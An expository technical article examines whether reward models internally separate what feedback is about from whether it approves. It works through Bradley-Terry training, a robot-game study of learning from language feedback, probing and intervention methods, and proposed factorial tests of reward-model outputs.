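# Do learned reward models separate what feedback is about from whether it approves?

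## What reward models are and what separating topic from approval means

A reward model is a neural network that outputs numbers representing what people want or prefer. Engineers use reward models when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule for it. For example, nobody has a formula for tact, but most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful. The network learns from examples to predict such judgements. Its predictions then replace the human judge in training another system, which may need far more judgements than people have time to give.

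A judgement is about a topic, and it approves or disapproves of that topic. A designer can build a reward model that works out the topic and the approval separately and then combines them. Engineers train most reward models end to end instead, so any internal organisation comes from training. Whether training alone produces the same separation is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the type of reward model and on what counts as separation.

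### Two types of reward model

A *feedback-reading model* takes a person's comment on what an agent did and infers which features of the world that person values. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied this problem in a game where a learner steers a robot around a screen collecting coloured shapes, while a teacher who can see what each shape is worth sends chat messages. They write the teacher's preferences as a list of weights $w$, one per feature, so that the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

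$$R(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features present. With a weight of 8 on pink squares and −5 on blue circles, picking up one of each earns 3. The model has to recover $w$ from messages such as "Good job", and it also needs a record of what the robot just did, because "Good job" names no feature at all. Sumers and colleagues compared a hand-designed model, which splits each comment into a sentiment and the features it targets, with a trained network that has no built-in split. In the more recent formal treatment in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), the agent likewise acts, receives text in return and never observes the reward itself.

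A *response-scoring model* takes a prompt and a response and gives the response one score. Chatbot developers rely on this type. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models are usually built. Crowdworkers follow the developer's guidelines and mark which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, often weighing several aims at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Engineers then take an existing language model and attach a reward head, a small final layer that turns the network's last internal state into the score.

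The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and that A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

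Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ small across all the comparisons. This quantity is large when the rejected response outscores the chosen one and close to zero when the chosen response is well ahead.

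Only the difference between scores enters the formula. If both responses to a prompt are about dogs, a bonus for dogs cancels out, so training on that comparison doesn't directly change the bonus. The bonus matters when only one response mentions dogs. The label records which response won but not why, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes as causal ambiguity. If winning responses happen to mention dogs more often than losing ones, a network can lower its training loss by scoring responses that mention dogs higher.

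To train a chatbot, developers have it generate responses, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. Practitioners call the whole procedure, from collecting comparisons to adjusting the chatbot, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Topic, valence and approval

The *topic* of a text is what it refers to. In a feedback-reading model, the topic is the features the comment is about. *Valence* is the positive or negative charge of the words, or of the event they describe. *Approval* is the evaluation of the topic. A feedback-reading model has to infer the commenter's approval, while in a response-scoring model the approval is the model's own score.

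| Text | Topic | Valence | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cruelty", as an answer to "What is the worst thing?" | cruelty | negative | should be high: a good answer |
| "Cruelty", as an answer to "What is the best thing?" | cruelty | negative | should be low |
| "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" | being in the kitchen | negative | unfavourable |
| "You should have gone left" | going left | neutral | favourable to left, critical of the route taken |
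| "Pink circles", sent as advice | pink circles | neutral | favourable by implication |

The two "cruelty" rows share a topic and a valence and differ only in approval. Real response-scoring models capture some of this difference. Christian and colleagues found that they give negative words higher scores when the prompt asks for the worst thing ever.

The comment "You should have gone left" contains no negative word, so software that counts positive and negative words would miss the criticism. Whether the comment is favourable depends on which route it is about, since it favours the left-hand route and faults the one the agent chose. A feedback-reading model that correctly identified approval or disapproval but attached it to the wrong route would learn the opposite of what the teacher meant.

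In ordinary text, people usually praise with pleasant words and complain with unpleasant ones, so a network can often predict approval from valence, the pleasantness of the words, alone. An internal signal that does this is a *spurious valence feature*. It predicts approval in the training data only because valence and approval usually occur together there. On ordinary examples, it looks the same as a real approval signal.

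### When approval sticks to a topic

A reward model that ties approval to a topic will raise or lower a response's score merely for mentioning it, and a chatbot trained with that model will learn to mention the topic more or less often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. It traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets staff checked, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. Developers applied the signal only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when that setting was off. OpenAI does not describe how it built the signal, so the case is better evidence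 of how rewarding a topic affects a chatbot than of how a reward model comes to favour one.

The same mechanism can do harm. Christian and colleagues found that some reward models give very low scores to words for minority groups, even as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, but this is hard to check because the data is poorly documented. Training a chatbot to maximize such scores could teach it to avoid mentioning those groups.

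Topic should sometimes affect a score. A response that explains how to make a nerve agent deserves a low score because of what it is about, and a teacher who likes pink squares does approve of pink squares. *Separation* requires only that distinct internal variables represent topic and approval, that each can change without the other, and that the network then combines them. The opposite is *entanglement*, in which the internal signal for approval changes with the topic when it should not, or the reverse.

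### Tools for looking inside a network

A network processes its input in a series of *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. One can treat a list of activations as a point in a space with many dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property appears to vary, for instance from disapproval to approval.

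A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. *Patching* replaces activations from one run with those from another to see whether the output changes accordingly. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations and *removal* deletes one, also to see how the output changes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

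*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and places its methods on a spectrum from correlation to causation. Behavioural tests show what a model does, probes locate information, and interventions on the internals give evidence about how the model produces its output.

### Three levels of separation

Separation can mean three things of increasing strength, roughly in line with that spectrum.

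- *Behavioural separation*: the outputs are what they would be if the model handled topic and approval separately.
- *Readable separation*: a probe can recover both topic and approval from the activations.
- *Causal separation*: the model uses topic and approval as separate variables, so that changing one inside the network changes the output accordingly and leaves the other alone.

Suppose a small feedback-reading model receives only four comments, "pink is good", "pink is bad", "blue is good" and "blue is bad", and has to output one weight for pink and one for blue. The right answers are, in order, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A *factored* network would represent the topic (the colour) in one place and approval (+1 or −1) in another, and multiply them.

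Another network could also give the right answers but have a layer that holds only the two final weights. In that layer, the two pink comments sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose midpoint is (0, 0), and the two blue comments have the same midpoint. No straight line can separate the pink comments from the blue ones, so a linear probe can't read the topic from this layer, even though the network's behaviour is perfect. A more flexible probe would succeed by checking which weight is further from zero, so "readable" always means readable at a certain layer by a certain kind of probe.

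A *lookup* network has four internal units, one for each complete comment. The pink weight is the "pink is good" unit minus the "pink is bad" unit, and the blue weight works the same way. A linear probe can read approval without error by adding the two "good" units and subtracting the two "bad" ones, and it can read the colour just as easily. But the network has no approval variable. Pushing the activations for "pink is bad" along the probe's approval direction until the pink weight flips from −1 to 1 also moves the blue weight from 0 to 2. The output then implies that the teacher strongly likes blue, which the comment never mentioned. In the factored network, the same change flips the pink weight and leaves the blue weight at 0.

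The two networks also differ on comments outside the training set. If the training set included a third colour, green, but only praise for it, the factored network could apply its existing approval variable to "green is bad", whereas the lookup network would have no unit for that comment.

Trained networks show these gaps too, though the clearest demonstrations do not come from reward models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search and others from ordinary training by gradient descent. The evolved networks were much closer to a factored organisation, while the trained ones had split and tangled the same information. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but results from tiny image networks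 cannot establish this. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple linear networks, shows that networks computing exactly the same function can differ in what a linear probe recovers from their hidden layers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) illustrates the difference between readable and causal separation in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding activations flipped the answer even though probes found little there. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the activations it reads affect the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers deleted the information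 a probe used and found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that information.

Establishing causal separation therefore requires an intervention, and even a successful intervention is not conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model's behaviour may be only one of several structures in the network that represent the same concept.

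## The first comparison of a hand-designed split with a trained network

Sumers and colleagues compared hand-designed models with a trained network in a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2021. In the abstract they report that the trained network "learns representations similar to our models", and they suggest that the split between topic and approval reflects something in the data itself. If so, a designer who builds in that split is only specifying what a network would learn anyway. The experiment is small, though, and the analysis behind the claim of similarity is narrower than the word "representations" suggests.

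### The game and the messages

The experimenters recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and formed 104 pairs of one teacher and one learner. Each pair played ten levels. Each level had 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen, and each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner had eight seconds to steer the robot, enough time to reach one corner and collect some or all of the objects there. The teacher then had unlimited time to send chat messages. Both players earned a bonus that depended on the learner's score.

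The learner saw only coloured shapes. Colour encoded whether an object's value was positive or negative, and shape encoded how large that value was, so for one teacher pink triangles might be worth 1 to 3 points and pink squares 8 to 10. Sumers and colleagues shuffled the colours and shapes to make 36 such codes, so knowing that one teacher likes pink doesn't help predict what the next one likes.

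The paper distinguishes three forms of feedback, following research on how human teachers give it. *Evaluative* feedback praises or criticises what the learner just did, *imperative* feedback names what the learner should have done instead, and *descriptive* feedback comments on the features themselves. Evaluative messages appeared in 63 per cent of episodes and descriptive ones in 34 per cent. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. They returned to descriptions on the sixth level, where learners did badly.

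### How the hand-designed models read a message

The hand-designed models reduce each message to a sentiment $\zeta$, which is a single positive or negative number, and a list $\mathbf{f}$ of the features that the sentiment concerns. Sumers and colleagues call this *aspect-based sentiment analysis*. The technique extracts opinions about particular aspects of a thing, such as a phone's battery or its screen, where ordinary sentiment analysis gives one overall verdict. A product review usually names the aspect it is about. "Good job" doesn't, so the models need a rule for finding the target:

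$$\mathbf{f} = \begin{cases} n_\phi(\tau) & \text{if the message is evaluative} \\ n_\phi(G(u)) & \text{if it is imperative} \\ I(u) & \text{if it is descriptive} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the message, $\tau$ is what the robot just did, and $n_\phi$ counts the features in a set of actions. $G(u)$ is the set of actions that the message refers to, and $I(u)$ puts a 1 against each feature that the message names. Some messages from the game show the rule at work:

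| Message | Form | Target | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | evaluative | what the robot just collected | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | evaluative | what the robot just collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | imperative | the objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | descriptive | blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | descriptive | yellow | −16 |

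The form of the feedback is a third ingredient alongside topic and approval, since it determines where to look for the topic.

The models then treat the sentiment as a noisy measurement of how much the teacher values the target:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top}w,\ \sigma^2).$$

The entries of $\mathbf{f}$ are rescaled to add up to 1, so the expected sentiment is the average worth of the features that the message concerns. Before the first message, each weight has mean 0 and variance 25, which puts about 95 per cent of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 1/2. With these settings, the best estimate after one message is

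$$\hat{w} = \frac{25\,\zeta}{25\,\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert^2 + \tfrac12}\ \mathbf{f},$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\mathbf{f}$.

The statement "I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16. If yellow is a single feature, its weight moves from 0 to $25 \times (-16)/25.5$, or about −15.7. But the trained network has nine outputs, which suggests one weight for each combination of colour and shape. In that case "yellow" covers three weights with a target value of 1/3 each, and all three move to about −15.1.

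The model spreads praise over everything the robot did. Suppose the robot has collected two pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher's praise has a sentiment of +17. The target values are 2/3 and 1/3, so the weight for pink squares moves to about 19.7 and the weight for blue circles to about 9.8. The model can't determine which objects earned the praise, and it represents this uncertainty as a correlation of about −0.9 between its errors in the two weights, because if one deserves less credit the other must deserve more. If the teacher then calls blue circles bad, with a sentiment of −16, their weight drops to −15.4 and the weight for pink squares rises to 31.8. A comment about one feature can therefore properly change the estimate for another, and tests of a trained model for entanglement must allow for this.

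These estimates are larger than the true values, which never exceed 10, because Sumers and colleagues chose the sentiment scale by searching for the setting that worked best. This does little harm because the robot goes for the objects with the highest estimated total, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which total is highest.

### The literal and pragmatic versions

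The *literal* model does all this with simple tools. VADER, a sentiment program designed for social media, rates each message between −1 and 1, and the model multiplies the rating by 30. A small classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled messages from pilot games, identifies the form of feedback. Hand-written text patterns find the features, for example by counting "magenta" and "violet" as pink.

Sentiment scoring goes wrong when teachers leave their approval unstated. VADER finds no sentiment in "pink circles", which gives $\zeta = 0$. If that zero is taken at face value, the update rule leaves the weight at 0 and cuts its variance from 25 to about 0.5. The model then rates pink circles as worthless with near certainty, although the teacher presumably meant that they are valuable.

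The *pragmatic* model adds two assumptions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. When it detects no sentiment, it uses a default of +15, which moves the weight for pink circles to about 14.7. After each update, it also makes a negative update for every feature the message left out, on the theory that people mention what is useful.

### The trained network

The trained network takes in the message and a count of the features the robot just collected, and it has no sentiment program, synonym list or rule for finding targets. Each word has an *embedding*, a list of 30 numbers that training adjusts, and the network averages the embeddings of all the words in the message. This average and the feature counts pass through one hidden layer of 128 units to nine outputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.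 Assuming there are nine feature counts to match the nine outputs, the network has roughly 6,300 adjustable numbers besides the embeddings. Training moves the outputs towards the teacher's true reward weights, with no separate target for sentiment, topic or form.

Most human learners did well, so a network trained on every game could have learned to be positive by default. To prevent this, Sumers and colleagues dropped positive-scoring games until there were as many as negative-scoring ones, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They then rewrote each episode under all 36 codes, swapping colours and shapes in both the messages and the feature counts, which produced 13,968 versions. For example, "Pink squares are good" might become "blue circles are good", with the reward weights changed to match.

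The rewriting stops the network from learning that pink is good in general. It also builds in a symmetry between colours, so the designers supplied part of whatever structure the network learned. But it doesn't change how teachers talk, so if they mostly name a colour to recommend it, they still do so in every rewritten copy.

### Scores

Another 148 people taught the three models live. The score is the percentage of the best possible total, averaged over the ten levels. Sumers and colleagues also replayed messages from the human games to each model. In another test, each model learned from messages drawn at random from many teachers and then played 100 new levels.

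| Learner | Live | Replayed | Many teachers, all messages | Evaluative only | Descriptive only | Imperative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Trained network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Human learner | 44.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

In live play, the literal model and the network performed equally well. A regression that pooled live and replayed games put the network 3.8 points behind the literal model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from 11.8 points behind to 4.3 points ahead. The pragmatic model beat the network by 11.5 points and the literal model by 7.8, and both intervals exclude zero. The abstract reports that both hand-designed models did statistically significantly better than the network, but the pairwise comparisons support this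 only for the pragmatic one. The split by itself gave no clear advantage, so the gain seems to have come from the pragmatic model's extra assumptions about how people talk.

The human score is only a rough benchmark. Unlike the models, the human learners saw their score after each level, which gave them extra information about the rewards. They were also recruited through a different platform.

The scores don't isolate the effect of the split either. The hand-designed models started with a sentiment dictionary and a list of colour words, while the network had to learn both from a few hundred episodes. The hand-designed models also tracked how their errors about different weights were related, but Sumers and colleagues combined the network's estimates across episodes one feature at a time. For the network, a later complaint about blue circles therefore couldn't shift earlier praise onto pink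 squares the way it did in the worked example.

When the messages came from many teachers, the network overtook the literal model, and on evaluative messages it had the highest score of the three. It has no score for imperative messages because its input didn't include what was in the other corners, so it couldn't determine which objects "top left" refers to.

### What the analysis examined

The evidence for similar representations is a figure of the network's responses to several messages about one trajectory, captioned "Inference network output given this trajectory". It shows the nine reward weights the network outputs and nothing from the 128 hidden units. Sumers and colleagues do not describe probing those units or intervening on them, so they tested only behaviour among the three levels of separation.

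When a message names a feature, the network raises that feature's weight whatever the robot has been doing. When a message only praises or criticises, the network adjusts the weights of the features the robot collected. It learned from the reward weights alone, without labels marking messages as evaluative or descriptive, to take the topic from the message if it contains one and otherwise from the robot's record. This matches two of the three lines in the hand-written rule.

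The network fails when a teacher names a feature in order to criticise it, as in "I think Yellow is bad". This is the most informative case among the descriptions, because a network can handle favourable ones without representing approval, just by raising the weight of any feature the message names. The pragmatic model similarly treats a named feature as good, but only when it detects no sentiment, so an explicit "bad" overrides that assumption. On descriptions, the trained network is closer to entangling topic with approval, since it treats a mention of a feature as an endorsement.

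Sumers and colleagues say the network failed because negative descriptions are rare in the data and because it averages its word embeddings. They don't report how rare these descriptions are or how far off the outputs were, but simple algebra shows what averaging does and doesn't prevent.

### Why the hidden layer has to combine topic and polarity

Imagine a version of the network without a hidden layer, so that the outputs are a linear function of the inputs. For a message of $n$ words with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the output for yellow is

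$$\hat{w}_{\text{yellow}} = a^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big) + b^{\top} n_\phi(\tau) + c,$$

where training sets $a$, $b$, $c$ and the embeddings. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes this output by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,a^{\top}(e_{\text{bad}} - e_{\text{good}}).$$

This expression doesn't include the other words in the message, so the replacement shifts yellow's weight by the same amount in "yellow is good" and in "blue is good". It should shift the weight a lot in the first message and not at all in the second, but no choice of embeddings can do both.

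Suppose the correct weight for yellow is 1 after "yellow is good", −1 after "yellow is bad", and 0 after either comment about blue. The linear network with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for both "good" messages and −0.5 for both "bad" ones, so criticism of blue lowers the weight for yellow as much as criticism of yellow does. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because a chain of linear functions is linear. Evaluative feedback has the same problem, because in a linear network the difference between the outputs for "good job" and "bad job" can't depend on what the robot collected.

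A hidden layer of the kind the trained network has can solve this. Let $y$ be 1 if the message mentions yellow and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s$ be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The correct weight is the product $ys$, which takes two hidden units:

$$ys = \max(0,\ y+s-1) - \max(0,\ y-s-1).$$

The first unit is active only for "yellow is good" and the second only for "yellow is bad". For messages of the same length, a network can compute both $y$ and $s$ from the averaged embeddings. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the failure on simple negative descriptions.

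Averaging prevents the network from interpreting messages where word order decides which judgement goes with which feature. "Pink is good, blue is bad" and "blue is good, pink is bad" contain the same words, so their averages are the same and the network must give them the same output. The literal model avoids this by splitting messages at punctuation. For a message as simple as "yellow is bad", the shortage of examples is a more plausible explanation than averaging. In data where teachers usually name features to recommend them, raising the weight of whatever the message names will usually be right.

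The two hidden units in the formula work like those of a lookup network, which has one unit for each complete comment. Some of the 128 hidden units must respond to combinations of topic and polarity, because each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If every unit responded to only topic or only polarity, each output would be a topic term plus a polarity term, and the network would have the same problem as the linear one.

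A probe might still recover topic and polarity from that layer, as it can in a lookup network. But the two could be separate variables only in the averaged embeddings, and they are separate there because teachers use different words for them. Even intervening on that average would add little to what an experimenter could learn by editing the message, because moving the average the right distance from "good" towards "bad" produces exactly the average for the same message with "bad" in place of "good".

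This network was thus too shallow to show a learned separation that goes beyond the wording. Testing for such a separation requires a network with more layers between the words and the point where topic and approval combine, as well as feedback like "You should have gone left", where no single word expresses the disapproval.

### How later systems learn rewards from language

Sumers and colleagues suggested using stronger language models as a next step, and later work largely did so. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) extended the problem to all kinds of language, from concrete instructions to abstract descriptions of the world. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) describe a move towards large language models that update a robot's reward function directly.

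In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model turns an instruction directly into weights for five named features. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), it writes the reward function as code. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines language, which specifies the relevant features, with demonstrations of the task. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) most closely follows the original split, using one language model to mark the features a comment concerns and another to propose how their weights should change. When a pretrained language model interprets the comment, the designer no longer has to write rules for sentiment and synonyms, but we can't tell from the resulting weights whether the model handled topic and approval separately.

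Another line of work learns from comparative comments such as "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, first train a network on pairs of robot movements, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence says nothing about which movement is better. "Move faster" can label a faster movement even if users want the robot to go slowly. The network learns representations $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ of the movements and $\psi$ of the sentence by minimising

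$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi^{\top}(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big),$$

which makes the sentence point in the direction of the change it describes. On new examples it pointed the right way 84.9 per cent of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9 per cent in another.

The system learns preferences only at the next stage. When a user watches a movement and comments on it, the system adds $\psi$ to the movement's representation to get an imaginary improved version, then trains a reward function to prefer that version under the Bradley-Terry model. The user could have commented on anything, so the training also favours this improvement over those that other comments would have produced. In a study with a real robot, users rated the result 23.9 per cent higher than the result of ordinary pairwise comparisons, and teaching was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient.

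Yang and colleagues' method separates reference from preference by training them at different stages, but it doesn't split the representation of a comment the way it was split in the robot game. "Move higher" and "move lower" ask for opposite changes to the same feature, and each is represented by a single vector that encodes both the feature and the direction of the change. The system treats every comment as a request, so it has no separate number for approval.

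Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, get approval and topic from different sources. The user picks the better of two robot movements and may add a reason. Suppose every comparison pits a large red box against a small blue one, and the user always prefers the large red one. The choices alone can't show whether size or colour matters, but "because it picks up the large box" can. A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. The reward for a movement with representation $\phi$ is $\phi^{\top}\theta$, and the part of it that lies along the reason is

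$$r_{\parallel} = \frac{(\phi^{\top}\psi)(\psi^{\top}\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}.$$

Training requires this part to account for the user's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for the two movements. The formula multiplies how well the movement fits the reason by how well the reason fits the task. This resembles the multiplication in the factored network, but Hwang and colleagues built it in by design. Their method's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of competing methods when the accompanying features changed, such as when colours swapped between large and small objects.

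*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also combines reading feedback with training on comparisons. A language model reads a written objective and labels which of two outcomes fits it better, and the system fits a reward function to those labels. In nearly all the settings tested, this reward function matched the true reward better than prompting a language model directly did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) keeps types of feedback separate and trains reward models on five of them, including evaluative and descriptive feedback, but the feedback is synthetic.

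*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a language model to produce responses that fit any given piece of feedback, then asks it for responses that fit favourable feedback. The method uses no reward number because much real feedback mixes praise and criticism, and a single number doesn't show which part of the response earned which.

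## Tests that vary topic and approval in the input

Behavioural separation is the weakest of the three levels, but experimenters can test it without access to a network's internals. They change either a text's topic or its evaluation, keep the other fixed, and compare the outputs. The method works for both types of reward model, though the largest published tests are of response-scoring models.

### The factorial test

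A *factorial* test crosses every topic on one list with every evaluation on another. For a feedback-reading model, two colours and two evaluations give four comments: "pink is great", "pink is poor", "blue is great" and "blue is poor". After each comment, the experimenter records the weight that the model gives to the named colour. Here are invented results for two models:

| Colour named | Separated model, "great" | Separated model, "poor" | Entangled model, "great" | Entangled model, "poor" |
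|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 8 | −4 | 8 | −4 |
| blue | 6 | −3 | 11 | 2 |

Every entry for the separated model is a topic value times an evaluation value. Pink has the topic value 1 and blue 0.75, while "great" is worth 8 and "poor" −4. In general, a table $T$ with topics in its rows and evaluations in its columns passes the test if

$$T_{ij} = t_i\, e_j.$$

Such a table has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A 2-by-2 table with nonzero entries has rank one exactly when its two diagonal products are equal. For the separated model, $8 \times (-3)$ and $-4 \times 6$ are both −24. For the entangled model, the products are 16 and −44. The entangled model adds 5 to blue's weight whenever a comment mentions blue, so it treats criticism of blue as mild approval, much like the robot-game network's error on negative descriptions.

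Real outputs never fit a product perfectly, so an experimenter needs to measure how close they come. A natural measure is the share of the table's sum of squares that the best-fitting product accounts for. The individual entries need checking as well, because this share can be high even when some of them have the wrong sign. In the entangled table the share is 91 per cent, although the model gets the sign wrong for one comment in four.

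The literal hand-designed model from the robot game passes the test exactly, because its estimate after one message is the sentiment $\zeta$ times a factor that depends only on the features the message concerns. The pragmatic model can fail, even though it computes topic and sentiment separately by design. It lowers the weight of any feature a message leaves out, so if the experimenter records the pink weight after each of the four comments, both comments about blue lower it by the same amount. This adds a term that doesn't depend on the evaluation, and the table is no longer a product. An experimenter whose model fails the test therefore needs to find where the extra term comes from before concluding that the model is entangled.

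### Comments that evaluate two things

A model can pass the factorial test and still attach evaluations to the wrong topics. Suppose a model computes one overall sentiment for each comment and multiplies it by the list of features the comment mentions. It passes on comments about one colour, because its table is an exact product of topic and sentiment. But if the comment is "pink was great, blue was awful", with "great" worth 8 and "awful" worth −8, the overall sentiment is 0. Both weights stay at 0, even if the teacher swaps the two evaluations. A model that attaches each evaluation correctly would raise pink and lower blue, then do the opposite after the swap.

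Some mixed comments are easier to interpret than others. A network could interpret "pink was great, blue was awful" correctly by matching each evaluation to the nearest colour before it. This method fails on "the pink ones beside the blue ones were awful", because "awful" is closer to "blue" but criticises pink. "Pink, unlike blue, was great" is even harder, because no word in it directly criticises blue.

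The same idea works for a model that scores responses. The prompt can quote a review that praises pink and criticises blue, then ask which colour the reviewer liked. The model should score "pink" above "blue", and the order should reverse when the two judgements are swapped. The swap keeps the same answers and the same words in the review, so neither valence nor a fixed bonus for pink could produce the reversal.

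### Adapting the test to response scores

Response scores need a different calculation because Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A model can therefore add any constant to all its scores for one prompt. These constants can distort a product computed from the scores, even if the model separates topic from approval well.

Two opposite prompts offer a way round this. Let a word's score be $a+v$ as an answer to "What is the best thing?" and $a-v$ as an answer to "What is the worst thing?". Then

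$$a = \frac{s_{\text{best}} + s_{\text{worst}}}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}{2}.$$

The number $v$ is the part of the score that reverses with the question, and $a$ is the part that doesn't. A constant added to one prompt's scores shifts $a$ by the same amount for every word, and likewise $v$, so it leaves the ranking of words on each measure unchanged. Some invented scores show what the two numbers can distinguish:

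| Answer | "Best" | "Worst" | $a$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | 4 | −6 | −1 | 5 |
| "war" | −8 | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| a word with a penalty on its topic | −9 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| a word the model treats as bad | −9 | 3 | −3 | −6 |

The last two words score the same under "best", so only the second prompt shows whether the model penalises any mention of the topic or treats the thing itself as bad.

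With two prompts, this calculation only describes the scores. Any two numbers have a half-sum and a half-difference, so no result could contradict it. Testing whether the scores contain a prompt term multiplied by an answer term, after allowing each prompt and each answer its own constant, takes at least three prompts and three answers.

### Every one-word answer to "best" and "worst"

Christian and colleagues collected the data for such a comparison from ten open reward models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four were built from Google's Gemma 2 language models and six from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text, such as a word, a word fragment or a piece of computer code. The Gemma vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens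 and the Llama one about 128,000. The researchers also used two prompts asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

To measure valence, they used word lists that human experts had rated, one of which runs from −5 to 5. They then fitted the slope between a word's rating and its score, separately for positive and negative words. They also checked whether common words score higher than rare ones. The last three columns count models out of ten:

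| Prompt | Words that score higher | Steeper slope among | Models with that steeper slope | Models favouring common words | Same, allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "greatest" | positive | positive words | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| "best" | positive | positive words | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| "worst" | negative | negative words | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The reversal under "worst" shows that the models' scores depend on the question as well as on a word's valence. This rules out the simplest kind of entanglement, in which a model scores words only by how pleasant they are.

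The difference in steepness is less stable, since only half the models show it under "worst". It is still hard to explain if a model simply multiplies one fixed value per word by +1 for "best" and −1 for "worst", because the words with the steeper slope under one prompt would then also have it under the other. Christian and colleagues conclude that these models don't treat "best" as the simple inverse of "worst", and that the models may value words along several dimensions.

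A single approval variable could also produce this pattern if a later step transforms it nonlinearly. Suppose four words have the values 2, 1, −1 and −2, a "worst" prompt flips the signs, and the score is the exponential of the result. The scores are 7.4, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.1 under "best", and the same numbers appear in reverse order under "worst". The two positive words are then 4.7 apart under "best" but only 0.2 apart under "worst". All ten models had score distributions with a long upper tail, which a transformation like this would tend to produce. The reward head is linear, so the nonlinearity would have to arise earlier in the network.

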